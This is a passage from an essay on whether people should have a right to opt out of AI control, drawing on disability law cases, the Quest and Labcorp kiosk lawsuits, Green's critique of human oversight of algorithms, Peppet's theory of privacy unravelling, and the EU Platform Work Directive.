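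Relatives often want safety technology more than the person who has to live with it. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, allows a family member, friend or health professional to request an accommodation for someone else. According to Corada's *Requesting Reasonable Accommodation*, the disabled person may refuse an accommodation they don't need. For example, a father can refuse a device that stops his wheelchair at kerbs, even if his daughter requested it.

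The Act also limits what disabled people can demand from others. A business need not supply an aid that would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter its service. This partly answers the question of who pays for a human alternative, which weakened the case for a general right. The business must pay unless the cost is unreasonable for that particular business.

### The direct-threat test

An employer may exclude a disabled worker who poses a "direct threat". The U.S. Code (1999) defines this as a significant risk to the health or safety of others that reasonable accommodation cannot eliminate. A similar rule applies to businesses open to the public.

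The test grew out of a case about a teacher. Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, from 1966 until 1979, when the school board dismissed her after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years. She sued under an older law, section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers bodies that receive federal money. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law could protect people with contagious diseases, and that a court would usually have to make findings about the individual before deciding whether she was fit to teach. The findings had to rest on reasonable medical judgments about four things:

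- the nature of the risk, such as how the disease spreads
- its duration, meaning how long the carrier stays infectious
- its severity, meaning how badly it could harm third parties
- the probability that the disease will spread and cause harm

The court then had to ask whether the employer could reasonably accommodate her. According to the passage reproduced in LSU Law Center's *Communicable Diseases as a Handicap or Disability*, the reason for this procedure is that it protects people from "prejudice, stereotypes, or unfounded fear" while giving weight to genuine dangers to others. When Arline's case went back to the trial court, the judge found that she had been qualified to teach.

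EEOC examples reprinted in Corada's *The specific risk must be identified* show that the risk from a worker's condition can depend on treatment and on the job. A teacher with tuberculosis might be contagious for only two weeks with proper medication, so a two-week absence would remove the threat. A worker with epilepsy who has lost consciousness in the past year could endanger many people by driving a bus, but not by doing clerical work.

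This only partly conflicts with Huq's view that predictions may rely on data about similar people, because individual assessments use such data too. Doctors know how tuberculosis spreads from studying other patients. Under the test, an employer may use such evidence but must look beyond the diagnosis. Likewise, a clinic could not lock the override of every wheelchair user with a tremor merely because people with tremors crash more often. It would have to look at how each user drives. A blanket rule would treat two users in the hospital trial alike, even though LUCI greatly reduced one's incidents and made no difference to the other's.

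Individual assessments take time, and assessors have prejudices. A standard practical test, like a driving test, would be cheaper and less open to bias. American courts have also disagreed about whether an employer must prove that a worker poses a direct threat or the worker must prove that they don't. If people can lose the right to opt out only through demonstrated risk, the burden of proof must fall on whoever wants to restrict them. Otherwise, a wheelchair user would have to prove that they were safe before turning off any AI control.

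### Danger to oneself

The Act's definition of a direct threat mentions only risks to "others", but the EEOC wrote a regulation that also lets employers exclude workers who would endanger themselves. That regulation led to the most disputed direct-threat case.

Mario Echazabal had worked for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery for more than twenty years when he applied for a job with Chevron itself. Quimbee's *Echazabal v. Chevron U.S.A* recounts that the company's doctors found his liver wasn't working properly and decided that the refinery's chemicals would seriously damage it. Chevron refused to hire him, even though he was willing to take the risk.

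In *Echazabal II* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It accepted that Congress had wanted to end workplace paternalism, in which employers exclude disabled people for their supposed good on the basis of stereotypes. But according to the syllabus published by Managed Healthcare Executive, the EEOC could reasonably distinguish rejecting paternalism from ignoring documented risks to a particular employee, even one willing to accept them. The employer still had to assess the harm that this worker would probably face, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence.

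The National Council on Disability (2002), a federal advisory body, argued in a brief that ending paternalism was an overriding purpose of the Act, and that Congress regarded excluding people who endanger only themselves as paternalistic. The council's later *ADA Policy Brief Series #9* (2003) recommended restoring the definition to what the council believed Congress had intended.

A defender of the limited right has to side with the council. Documenting the risk makes the interference better informed, but Chevron would still be overruling an adult for his own good. Chevron's better argument concerned its own interests, including sick leave, lawsuits and its duties under workplace-safety law. Those costs are real, but if they were enough to override a refusal, a hospital or insurer could impose almost any AI system by citing its liability. Letting the person accept legal responsibility for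 the consequences would often be fairer.

The later proceedings in the Chevron case also show that a documented risk can easily turn out to be weakly supported. Chevron's doctors had no special training in liver disease, and in 2003 the appeals court refused to let Chevron win without a trial. The threat-to-self rule applies only to employment. The federal regulations for shops, transport and other public services still define a direct threat as a threat to others, so a shopping centre can't use the test to restrict a wheelchair user for his own safety.

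### The dignity of risk

Disability advocates argued against this sort of protection long before the ADA. In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who had worked with people with intellectual disabilities and visited services in Scandinavia, wrote about the "dignity of risk". He thought that carers who removed every danger from people's lives implied that they were incapable, and that too much safety could be degrading.

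An adult on foot can step off a kerb without asking permission or passing a strength test. If a wheelchair user needs a clinic's approval to do the same, the clinic gives them lower standing than other adults, even if its estimate of the danger is right. The harm is the unequal treatment, so better accident statistics can't remove it. Under Waldron's right to do wrong, a bad choice may still be the person's own. The argument from equal treatment adds Perske's point that denying one group the ordinary choices other people make insults that group.

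The phrase "dignity of risk" can be abused. A care service could withdraw staff to save money and use the phrase to justify the resulting falls. But someone left without support hasn't chosen the risk in the way that someone who knowingly declines help has. Perske's argument supports offering the AI system with a switch to turn it off, and explaining honestly what may happen when it is off.

People who struggle to understand that explanation are a harder case. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity, and safeguards must respect their "rights, will and preferences".

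In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further, saying that a person's will and preferences must replace their "best interests" as the standard for decisions about adults. It said that if serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, supporters should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, based for instance on what they used to value.

On this approach, if a man with dementia keeps pressing the override, his carers should give weight to the preference he has expressed. They should find out whether he wants to go somewhere, dislikes the jerking of the chair or has mistaken the button for a horn. They shouldn't disable the override simply because an expert thinks he would be safer. But the committee's reading is controversial. Canada and Australia stated when they ratified the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making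 in some circumstances, and the United States has signed the convention without ratifying it.

Article 12 puts disabled people's decisions on the same legal footing as everyone else's, which are subject to rules against endangering others. It doesn't address how to handle risks to pedestrians.

### When AI makes independence possible

Some disabled people can act only with the help of an AI system, even though others might want to escape its restrictions. The least skilled driver in the LUCI trial, for example, may need the assistance to move around a hospital without a carer. If it were removed to give that driver manual control, someone else would have to push the wheelchair.

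A rule that requires a capable human at the controls can keep some disabled people from traveling alone. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. That December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules requiring every automated car on public roads to carry a licensed driver who could take over. Those rules would have kept Mahan from riding alone in California. The state later allowed cars without a driver under rules that took effect in 2018.

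Roy's manifesto calls for a steering wheel in every vehicle, which need not exclude anybody as long as the car can also drive itself. Requiring a human to drive would exclude people who cannot. A right to opt out of AI control should leave other people free to accept it. Disability advocates and campaigners for human driving could both support a car that offers the choice, subject to whatever limits the safety of others requires.

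The direct-threat test also favours AI assistance. Before excluding someone as dangerous, an employer or business has to consider whether a reasonable change would remove the danger, and software that prevents collisions might be that change. A factory that would once have barred a worker from a powered vehicle might now have to consider one that brakes by itself. But as the assistance improves, the factory may more often be able to exclude people who decline it.

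### When the human alternative is second-class

Being able to ask for a person does little good if that person is hard to find. Blind patients in the United States have sued over this problem with check-in kiosks at medical laboratories. The kiosks are ordinary touchscreens without AI, but the cases concern what a company owes people when it makes a machine the default and offers human help only as an exception.

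Quest Diagnostics, which collects blood and urine samples, decided in 2016 to replace its paper sign-in sheets with iPads. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2023), the screens had no tactile markings or speech, so a blind patient couldn't find the on-screen help button. Quest relied on the staff who draw blood to help, but they came into the waiting room only between patients because, as one manager wrote in an email, they couldn't leave a needle in someone's arm to sign someone else in.

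Julian Vargas, who is blind, went to a Quest centre in Los Angeles in June 2019. He felt his way round the room looking for a window or a bell and called "hello" several times. After 10 to 15 minutes a phlebotomist came out and directed him to the kiosk. When he couldn't use it, she asked him to wait, came back about five minutes later and took his personal details. Sighted patients could enter theirs privately and see their place in the queue.

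Quest pointed out that blind patients did get their blood tests, usually without a long wait. The judge replied that access alone wasn't enough, relying on an earlier case about a woman with muscular dystrophy who wanted to use a Segway at Disneyland. She could have used a wheelchair or scooter, but a Segway would have spared her the pain of repeatedly sitting and standing and kept her at eye level with other visitors. The appeals court held that Disney had to take reasonable steps to make her experience more like that of other guests. By this standard, Quest had failed Vargas, who had no way to tell anyone he had arrived. The judge called the resulting uncertainty a "dignitary injury".

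Quest had meanwhile added a three-finger swipe that checks in a blind patient and alerts staff. When Vargas tried it in 2021, he waited about 17 minutes, though the kiosk had estimated about three. An expert who visited 24 centres had technical trouble with the swipe at all of them.

In February 2025, in *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld both the ruling against Quest and a limit on the remedy. Quest has to provide a reliable way of "quickly and easily summoning a phlebotomist", but doesn't have to install new kiosks. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts. The trial judge planned to monitor Quest's compliance for two years, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

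A parallel lawsuit against Labcorp, another testing company, has taken longer. Public Citizen's *LabCorp v. Davis* says that Labcorp cut staff when it introduced its kiosks in 2016 and passed over a model that blind people could use. Labcorp argued that blind patients could check in at the front desk, The Arc reports. But the appeals ruling attached to Labcorp's Supreme Court petition (Labcorp, 2024) found that Vargas, a plaintiff, had to wait until an employee noticed him. He couldn't hold his place in the queue as sighted patients could.

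The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a class action for damages could include people who had suffered no injury. Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the Court dismissed the case on 5 June 2025 without answering that question, over Justice Kavanaugh's dissent. The dismissal left the class in place and sent the dispute back to the lower courts, and the Supreme Court did not rule on what Labcorp owes its blind patients.

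Other courts may accept less. In 2021 a federal judge in Maryland ruled for Walmart against blind shoppers who couldn't use its self-checkout machines. The Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *U.S. Federal Judge Rules for Walmart, against Blind Shoppers, in Self-checkout Kiosk* (2021) criticises the decision but interprets it as implicitly excluding kiosks that affect privacy. A clerk who scans groceries learns much less about a customer than one who types in medical details in front of a waiting room.

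The federal rule behind the Quest decision is a useful standard for any human alternative to AI. It requires a business to give help in an accessible form and on time, and to protect the disabled person's privacy and independence. A bank that let applicants refuse its scoring system but made them wait six weeks for a loan officer would fail the timeliness requirement. The standard requires a comparable experience, so the officer wouldn't have to be as fast as the machine.

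Patients who don't speak English well face a different problem, because they may not be able to tell when a machine has made a mistake. A translated leaflet could change "once a day" to "eleven times a day" and still read well. The US health department (HHS) addressed this in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation in three situations listed by LanguageLine: when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, and when the original is complex, technical or non-literal.

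While preparing the rule, HHS acknowledged that machine translation had improved but said the studies it reviewed all found error rates too high for use in health care, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies predate today's translation systems, so the factual case for checking every critical text may have weakened, but patients still can't spot the errors that remain.

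The rule protects patients by default, because they don't have to object or even know that software produced the text. That is an advantage over an opt-out that nobody could use intelligently. HHS also guards against patients being pressured to give up a professional interpreter for spoken language. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, a patient who wants to do without one has to say so in private, through a qualified interpreter and without the adult who came with them.

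The translation requirement still appears to be in force. A Texas court stayed parts of the 2024 rule in August 2024 in a dispute over gender identity, and PolicyRisk's *HHS Refines Civil Rights Health Complaint Forms* (2026) shows HHS revising its complaint forms to reflect the order. But in December 2024 HHS sent health organisations a letter explaining the language provisions, and a year later the National Health Law Program (2025) still described the rule as governing health providers.

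### The kerb and the corridor

Suppose an AI-controlled wheelchair stops at a kerb beside an empty road, and later slows to a crawl in a crowded hospital corridor. Both times, the user tries to override it. The four factors that *Arline* set out for judging the risk from a contagious disease also apply to the risk from overriding the chair in each case.

| Factor | Empty kerb | Crowded corridor |
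|---|---|---|
| Nature | The chair may tip over with its user | The chair may hit people on foot |
| Duration | A few seconds | Until the user is through the crowd |
| Severity | Possibly serious for the user, nothing for anyone else | Usually bruises, but a frail patient could fall and break a hip |
| Probability | Depends on the step and the user's skill | Depends on the speed, the crowd and the user's record |

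No one else is in danger at the kerb, so under the limited right the override should clearly work, even for a user who is likely to fall. The maker can warn the user, and the clinic can offer training. A clinic that followed the rule in *Echazabal* might still lock the button if it had good evidence of the risk to this particular user. By Perske's argument, that would be wrong.

In the corridor, the user may lose the override only if somebody shows that this user, driving without assistance, poses a significant risk to the people there. A driver who rarely hits anything keeps the override. With a poor driver, the hospital should first look for a smaller restriction. LUCI's override lasts 20 seconds, long enough to travel about 36 metres at 4 miles an hour, the British speed limit for powered chairs on pavements. A chair could instead move at a slow walking pace during an override whenever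 people are near. The user would still steer, and a hard collision would be unlikely.

Locking the override button completely is also dangerous, because a user who can't overrule a false alarm could be stuck in the middle of a crowd, or in a doorway during a fire. Locking it for every user as soon as a chair's sensors detect a crowd would carry the same risk, and would also skip the individual inquiry that the direct-threat test requires. A low speed limit for every powered chair is easier to defend, since it requires no judgement about any particular user and still lets them move.

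The direct-threat test works less well for cars. A sober, careful driver with a clean record probably isn't a direct threat to anyone, since the chance of injuring somebody on a given trip is tiny. But millions of such drivers together could still kill thousands of people a year who might have survived if the cars had been automated. The individual inquiry that protects a teacher from other people's fears misses this kind of harm, because no single driver is responsible for much of it. Hansson's condition covers it by requiring that the whole system of risks give the people exposed to it a fair deal. So on public roads a limited right would need general rules about which risks everyone may impose, as well as evidence about the individual driver.

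## The case for collective safeguards instead of individual opt-outs

Road safety rules protect people without requiring anyone to refuse anything. Supporters of the fourth position would handle most AI control the same way. They can share many of the worries behind a right to opt out, such as biased scores and companies with too much power. But they think individual refusals leave a bad system running for everyone else, and that a right to refuse does little good once using it becomes expensive, awkward or impossible.

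### Oversight as cover for bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

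Green's argument against these policies runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify using controversial algorithms by promising that a person will oversee each decision.
2. Most studies find that people are bad at telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice.
3. So the promise doesn't remove the errors and biases that made the algorithm controversial.
4. It does make the algorithm look safe, and it moves the blame from the officials who chose it to the staff who operate it.
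5. So governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard.

Green's best example of the third step is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings about the tool and relied on judges' discretion. It then upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to look at a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries about errors still stand if it is.

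A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the fourth step. Police arrested a Black man after a face-recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the investigators.

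The second step depends on studies of reviewers' accuracy, though Green would object to some systems even if reviewers were excellent. A perfect reviewer would catch false matches, but the police could still use the correct ones to watch a whole neighbourhood, and critics would find it harder to argue against the system.

An opt-out could give agencies a similar excuse. A welfare agency could tell its critics that anyone who disliked the software was free to ask for a person. Green documents officials using oversight as an excuse, but doesn't document them using opt-outs that way. Green also notes that a right to human intervention after a decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. The argument is weaker against a right to refuse in advance, because a claimant who gets an entirely human decision from the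 start doesn't depend on anyone spotting a machine's mistakes.

### Approval before use

Green wants institutions to decide whether an algorithm should be used at all. In the first of two stages, the agency would publish its case for using the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system is. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in open and rigorous tests.

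| | Little need for individual judgement | Much need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also has to test the combination. Researchers would first run a laboratory experiment on how members of the public use the algorithm, then repeat it with the officials who would use it at work. The agency would go ahead only if the results suggested that the officials made better decisions with the algorithm and could oversee it properly.

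In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the proposal. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take public comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

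Michigan's unemployment software wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. A right to opt out would have helped those who knew about the software and thought to refuse it, but a requirement to publish test results before launch might have protected all of them.

The process covers only governments, and it depends on agencies reporting honestly. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring private employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for racial and sex bias. In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the missing audits don't prove that the others broke it. But collective safeguards, like opt-outs, can evidently exist in law and still achieve little. Green's version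 has the advantage that an agency may not use an algorithm without approval, so the system doesn't keep running if the agency does nothing.

### Humans before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, goes further than Green. In a paper presented in September 2026, he considers several purposes for the right to a human decision, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would replace a general right to a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision, with human involvement before, after and above the loop.

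Suppose a delivery company uses software to assign jobs and rate its riders. Riders' representatives could negotiate before the company installs the software, and a rider could challenge a bad rating afterwards. Someone could also regularly review ratings across all riders and change the software if it treated one group unfairly. That person would be better placed than any single rider to notice that the software penalised everyone who worked in a hilly district.

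A right can fail because organisations evade it, or because it achieves nothing even when they respect it. Only the second kind of failure counts against the right itself. Evasion is a reason to enforce the right better, and Uber's €825 million fine suggests that enforcement is possible. Whether a right to a human decision improves accuracy depends on how well human deciders perform, but its effect on dignity is harder to settle by measuring performance. An employee who approves whatever the screen shows gives the applicant no more respect than the software does, but this doesn't refute Allan's claim that a court owes a defendant a fellow citizen who listens. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* makes a milder criticism of human review, that a human in the loop might be a good start but often won't work.

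### When refusal costs money

Even people with a firm legal right to refuse may not be able to afford to use it. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains how this can happen without anyone withdrawing the right. The paper is about personal information, and one of its main examples is a monitor that records how a customer drives and sends the data to the insurer.

An imaginary insurer covers five drivers whose expected claims are 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, 600. It then offers optional monitors and charges monitored drivers their own expected claims. Drivers who cost less than the average accept, which raises the average for the unmonitored drivers.

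| Round | Drivers still unmonitored | Their premium | Who accepts the monitor next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 400, 600, 800, 1,000 | 600 | 200 and 400 |
| 2 | 600, 800, 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| 3 | 800, 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nobody gains by accepting |

Economists call this process unravelling. The last driver can still refuse the monitor, but this no longer hides anything, because the insurer assumes the worst about anyone who refuses. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. The executive expected everyone to join because "opting out does not help" once masses of people have opted in, and added that refusing draws more attention to a person than taking part.

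Unravelling can stop early if people care enough about what they would give up. Suppose each driver would pay up to 250 a year to avoid the monitor. The safest driver still accepts it, because the saving is 400. That raises the average claims of the others, and so their premium, to 700. The driver with claims of 400 would now save 300 and also accepts. The premium rises to 800, but the driver with claims of 600 would save only 200 and refuses the monitor. Three drivers remain unmonitored, and the one with claims of 600 pays 200 more than their own driving costs the insurer.

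Peppet discusses other obstacles, including the cost of disclosure and social norms against it. For instance, a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to a college that didn't require SAT scores found that women and African Americans more often withheld their scores, even reasonably good ones. He doubts that norms will hold where the information is worth a lot of money. Insurers are also sophisticated enough to draw conclusions from a refusal.

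Peppet finds it hard to say exactly what is wrong with unravelling, since dangerous drivers arguably have no right to make careful ones subsidise them. But one person's consent can put pressure on everybody else. A student told him that another woman was volunteering in job interviews that she didn't want children for the next five years. Female candidates who would have preferred to keep quiet now had to worry about how employers would interpret their silence.

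### Cheaper insurance for automated driving

Some insurers have begun to charge less for automated driving. Lemonade announced in January that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% while Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The offer started in Arizona, and in October Lemonade extended it to Teslas with an older onboard computer (Lemonade, 2026). Tesla's own insurance takes up to 10% off for drivers who use the system for more than half their miles (Carrier Management, 2026). The system still requires human supervision, so these customers haven't handed over control completely.

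The total saving is less than 50%, because Lemonade halves only the per-mile part of the price. Money, a personal-finance publication, describes an Arizona driver who was quoted a base premium of $98.64, plus about 10 cents for each mile driven by hand and 5 cents for each automated mile. Over 1,000 miles, the driver would pay about $199 driving entirely by hand and $149 using the system throughout, or about 25% less.

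Many insurers may not soon follow in pricing automated miles differently. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that before its industry does so, NAMIC, a trade association for American insurers, wants credible data on how often crashes happen, how bad they are, what causes them and what repairs cost.

Charging more for manual driving can be fair. If people cause more claims than the software does, the higher premium charges them for a risk they impose largely on others, which is consistent with a limited right to opt out. This pricing also differs from Peppet's case, because the cost of insuring an automated mile depends mostly on the software, so the insurer can learn little about someone's driving skill from their preference for manual driving. But Lemonade uses data from the car to distinguish automated miles from manual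 ones, so a driver who wants the cheaper rate for automated miles must accept monitoring. If the insurer also uses that data to judge how they drive, the unravelling Peppet describes can begin.

Governments could prevent this by banning companies from asking for the information, customers from revealing it, or companies from using it. Peppet thinks the first rarely works, because people with favourable information volunteer it. The second would interfere with free speech. He therefore favours a ban on use, such as the 2008 federal law that stops health insurers from using genetic test results to set prices.

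California has a rule of this kind for cars. As CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026) explains, it is the only US state that doesn't let insurers set prices using telematics, the data a car or phone sends about how someone drives. A bill before legislators in July would have allowed such pricing for drivers who agreed to tracking. The state's insurance department opposed the bill, as did consumer and privacy advocates.

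The bill would give drivers an option that nobody would have to take, but Peppet's argument suggests that those who refused could still end up paying more. A ban, however, stops careful drivers from trading their data for a discount, even if they would gladly do so. Peppet admits that such rules are paternalistic. Preventing pressure on people who refuse may therefore require limiting the choices of others who would accept.

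### When refusal is hard work

An opt-out is also useless to people who can't find it or don't manage to complete it. *Good Luck Opting Out*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, examined how 38 companies let people refuse the sale and sharing of their personal data, a right that 21 states now grant. It found eight kinds of manipulative design, including the lack of any clear way to opt out.

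Consumer Reports tested a similar right in California in 2020. It asked 543 volunteers to tell 214 data brokers not to sell their information, usually with three people trying each site. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of the three couldn't find the opt-out link, and on 12.6% none of them could.

People face the same problem in person at American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration uses face recognition to check that travellers match their identity documents. The agency says travellers may decline and have an officer check the document instead, without losing their place in the queue. In 2025 the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, published findings from more than 400 travellers' accounts of these checks. Many said nobody had told them they could refuse, and some described hostility when they tried. People with bad experiences are probably more likely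 to send in an account, so the findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

A 2020 audit partly supports this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a separate face-recognition programme run by the border agency. It found that signs were sometimes missing or out of date, and that notices gave limited information about how to decline. Even with perfect signs, a traveller with a flight to catch and a long queue behind them has a reason not to opt out.

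The data-sale studies don't directly measure refusals of AI decisions, but the incentives are similar. A company that saves money each time someone accepts an AI decision also designs the procedure for refusing one. Legislators can set part of that procedure themselves. California, for example, requires many businesses to honour a browser signal as a request not to sell the user's data. This collective rule is meant to make an individual right usable, since people can set a preference once instead of searching hundreds of sites for a link.

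### When the alternative disappears

Someone who finds the opt-out and can afford it still needs a competent person to do the work without AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that using AI may quickly erode that competence. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps during colonoscopies. The centres then did some examinations with AI and some without it, depending on the date.

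One study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using an AI system. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The researchers suspect that regular use of the system had made the doctors less attentive or less skilled when they worked without it.

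If using AI erodes doctors' skills, a patient who refuses the system gets a worse examination than the same doctor would have given before the hospital bought it. But the study can't prove that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. It was observational, it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382), so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate, so something besides lost skill may have changed, such as the mix of patients.

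Staff can disappear simply because too few people use them. Imagine that a bank keeps one loan officer, at a cost of £60,000 a year, for applicants who refuse its scoring system. Each application costs £100 if 600 people a year choose the officer, but £1,000 if only 60 do, which gives the bank a strong reason to charge for the service or close it. Everyone who accepts the scoring system for convenience slightly raises the cost of each application the officer still handles, even if they would be sorry to see the service go.

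A right to refuse AI also doesn't ensure that the person who does the work instead is good at it. Doctors might need to do regular colonoscopies without AI to keep their skills, and no patient can arrange that by refusing AI at their own appointment.

### Keeping the human service open

Organised groups can sometimes protect a human service that individuals could not. Noema reports that Pick n Pay, a South African supermarket chain, scrapped a trial of self-checkout machines after the country's largest union federation threatened to boycott them. A single shopper choosing to queue for a cashier would not have had that effect. But shoppers who might have liked the machines lost that option, and the unions were defending jobs more than customers' choices.

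Laws can keep offline services available alongside digital ones. In January 2024 the Brussels regional parliament passed an ordinance on digital public services that requires public bodies to maintain offline alternatives, including counters, telephone lines and post. Anyone may use these, whether they distrust computers, don't own one or want to talk to somebody. Since 2020 New York City has required most shops to accept cash, so a customer without a bank card doesn't have to persuade each shopkeeper to make an exception. Neither law is specifically about AI, but a public office with staff at the counter is also better able to offer a human decision.

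Two Swiss cantons have put a right to "digital integrity" in their constitutions. Geneva's voters approved it in June 2023 with 94% in favour, and Neuchâtel's did so in November 2024 with more than 91%. Geneva's text includes protection against abusive data processing and a right to an offline life. The wording is broad, so legislators and courts still have to decide what it requires, for example whether an office that opens two mornings a week is enough to satisfy the right to an offline life. Collective and individual protection can also go together, since in both cantons a majority created a right that one person can invoke.

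### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 combines the two more elaborately. It covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, who number 43 million according to the Oxford Faculty of Law. Adams-Prassl's research team drew up a blueprint for regulating management by algorithm, and the EU adopted several parts of it. The directive has rules for each point at which he wants humans involved.

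| Place | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Before | Consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated management system or changes one substantially |
| In the loop | Have a human take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account |
| After | Explain important decisions, answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or offer compensation |
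| Above | Evaluate the system's effects on workers at least every two years, with their representatives involved, and change or stop using it where necessary |

Under the directive, workers' representatives may bring in an expert to examine the system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country normally pays for one. This addresses a weakness of individual refusal, because a driver who suspects the software of favouring newcomers can't test that from their own phone. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while the worker is off duty, even if the worker consents. This prevents the unravelling that Peppet describes. If one driver could volunteer for emotional monitoring in exchange for better jobs, others might soon have to do the same.

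Consultation applies only to people who legally count as the platform's workers, while the rights to an explanation and human review also cover the genuinely self-employed. Anyone outside the negotiating group has to rely on individual rights. The deadline for national laws has only just passed, so nobody yet knows how well the directive works in practice.

### What a majority can take away

The main objection to collective safeguards is that a group can outvote the people who most need protection. Suppose a town of 10,000 people could save £100,000 a year, or £10 per resident, by replacing the staff of its benefits office with an AI system. A hundred residents, perhaps because they struggle to explain themselves to software, would each lose a service worth £800 a year to them. The change would win a vote because most residents would gain, and it would pass a simple cost-benefit test because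 the total loss of £80,000 is less than the saving. This could happen even if the town followed Green's procedure perfectly, with honest tests and a public hearing.

An individual right is supposed to prevent this result by letting the hundred residents insist on a human without first persuading the other 9,900. Defenders of collective safeguards can answer that rights also come from majorities, as in Geneva, and that a legislature can repeal most of them. But repealing a right is usually harder than closing an office, especially if the right is in a constitution and courts enforce it. A person with a right can also go to court right away, while someone who loses a council vote may have to wait for an election.

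The same danger exists inside groups that represent people against powerful companies. A drivers' union could accept constant face scans in return for higher pay, and most drivers might be pleased. A driver who objects on religious grounds, or whose face the system often fails to recognise, would bear a burden that the others don't. Consulting the union's representatives gives that driver a say but doesn't let them refuse the scans.

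An individual right to opt out can't fix a system that harms people without their knowledge, so collective safeguards are most useful for decisions by banks, employers and public agencies. They are a weaker substitute for a manual override, because the person at the controls may know something the designers don't. For example, a committee of wheelchair users could choose a sensible stopping distance for everyone's chairs, but that distance would still be wrong for a user who needs to press the chair against the bed to transfer safely.

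## How much people value control for its own sake

A wheelchair user who overrides the software to press the chair against the bed wants a result that the software would have prevented. Better software could remove that reason for the override. It would not help someone who wants to steer even when the machine steers just as well, because that person values control itself. Supporters and critics of a general right to opt out disagree about how much the wish for control itself should count. Waldron defends a right to make bad choices, which protects this wish. Huq, writing about human decision-makers, suspects that once a machine has resolved people's other complaints, the remaining objection is little more than taste.

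Experiments can test whether people want control when it brings them nothing else, and how much they will give up for it, but they can't show which side is right about morality.

### Paying to decide

People who say they like being in control may only mean that they expect to do better that way. To separate this motive from valuing control for its own sake, an experimenter can find out how likely someone thinks they and a delegate are each to succeed, then let them choose which to rely on. If they choose themselves despite rating the delegate's chances higher, the winnings they expect to lose are the price they pay for control.

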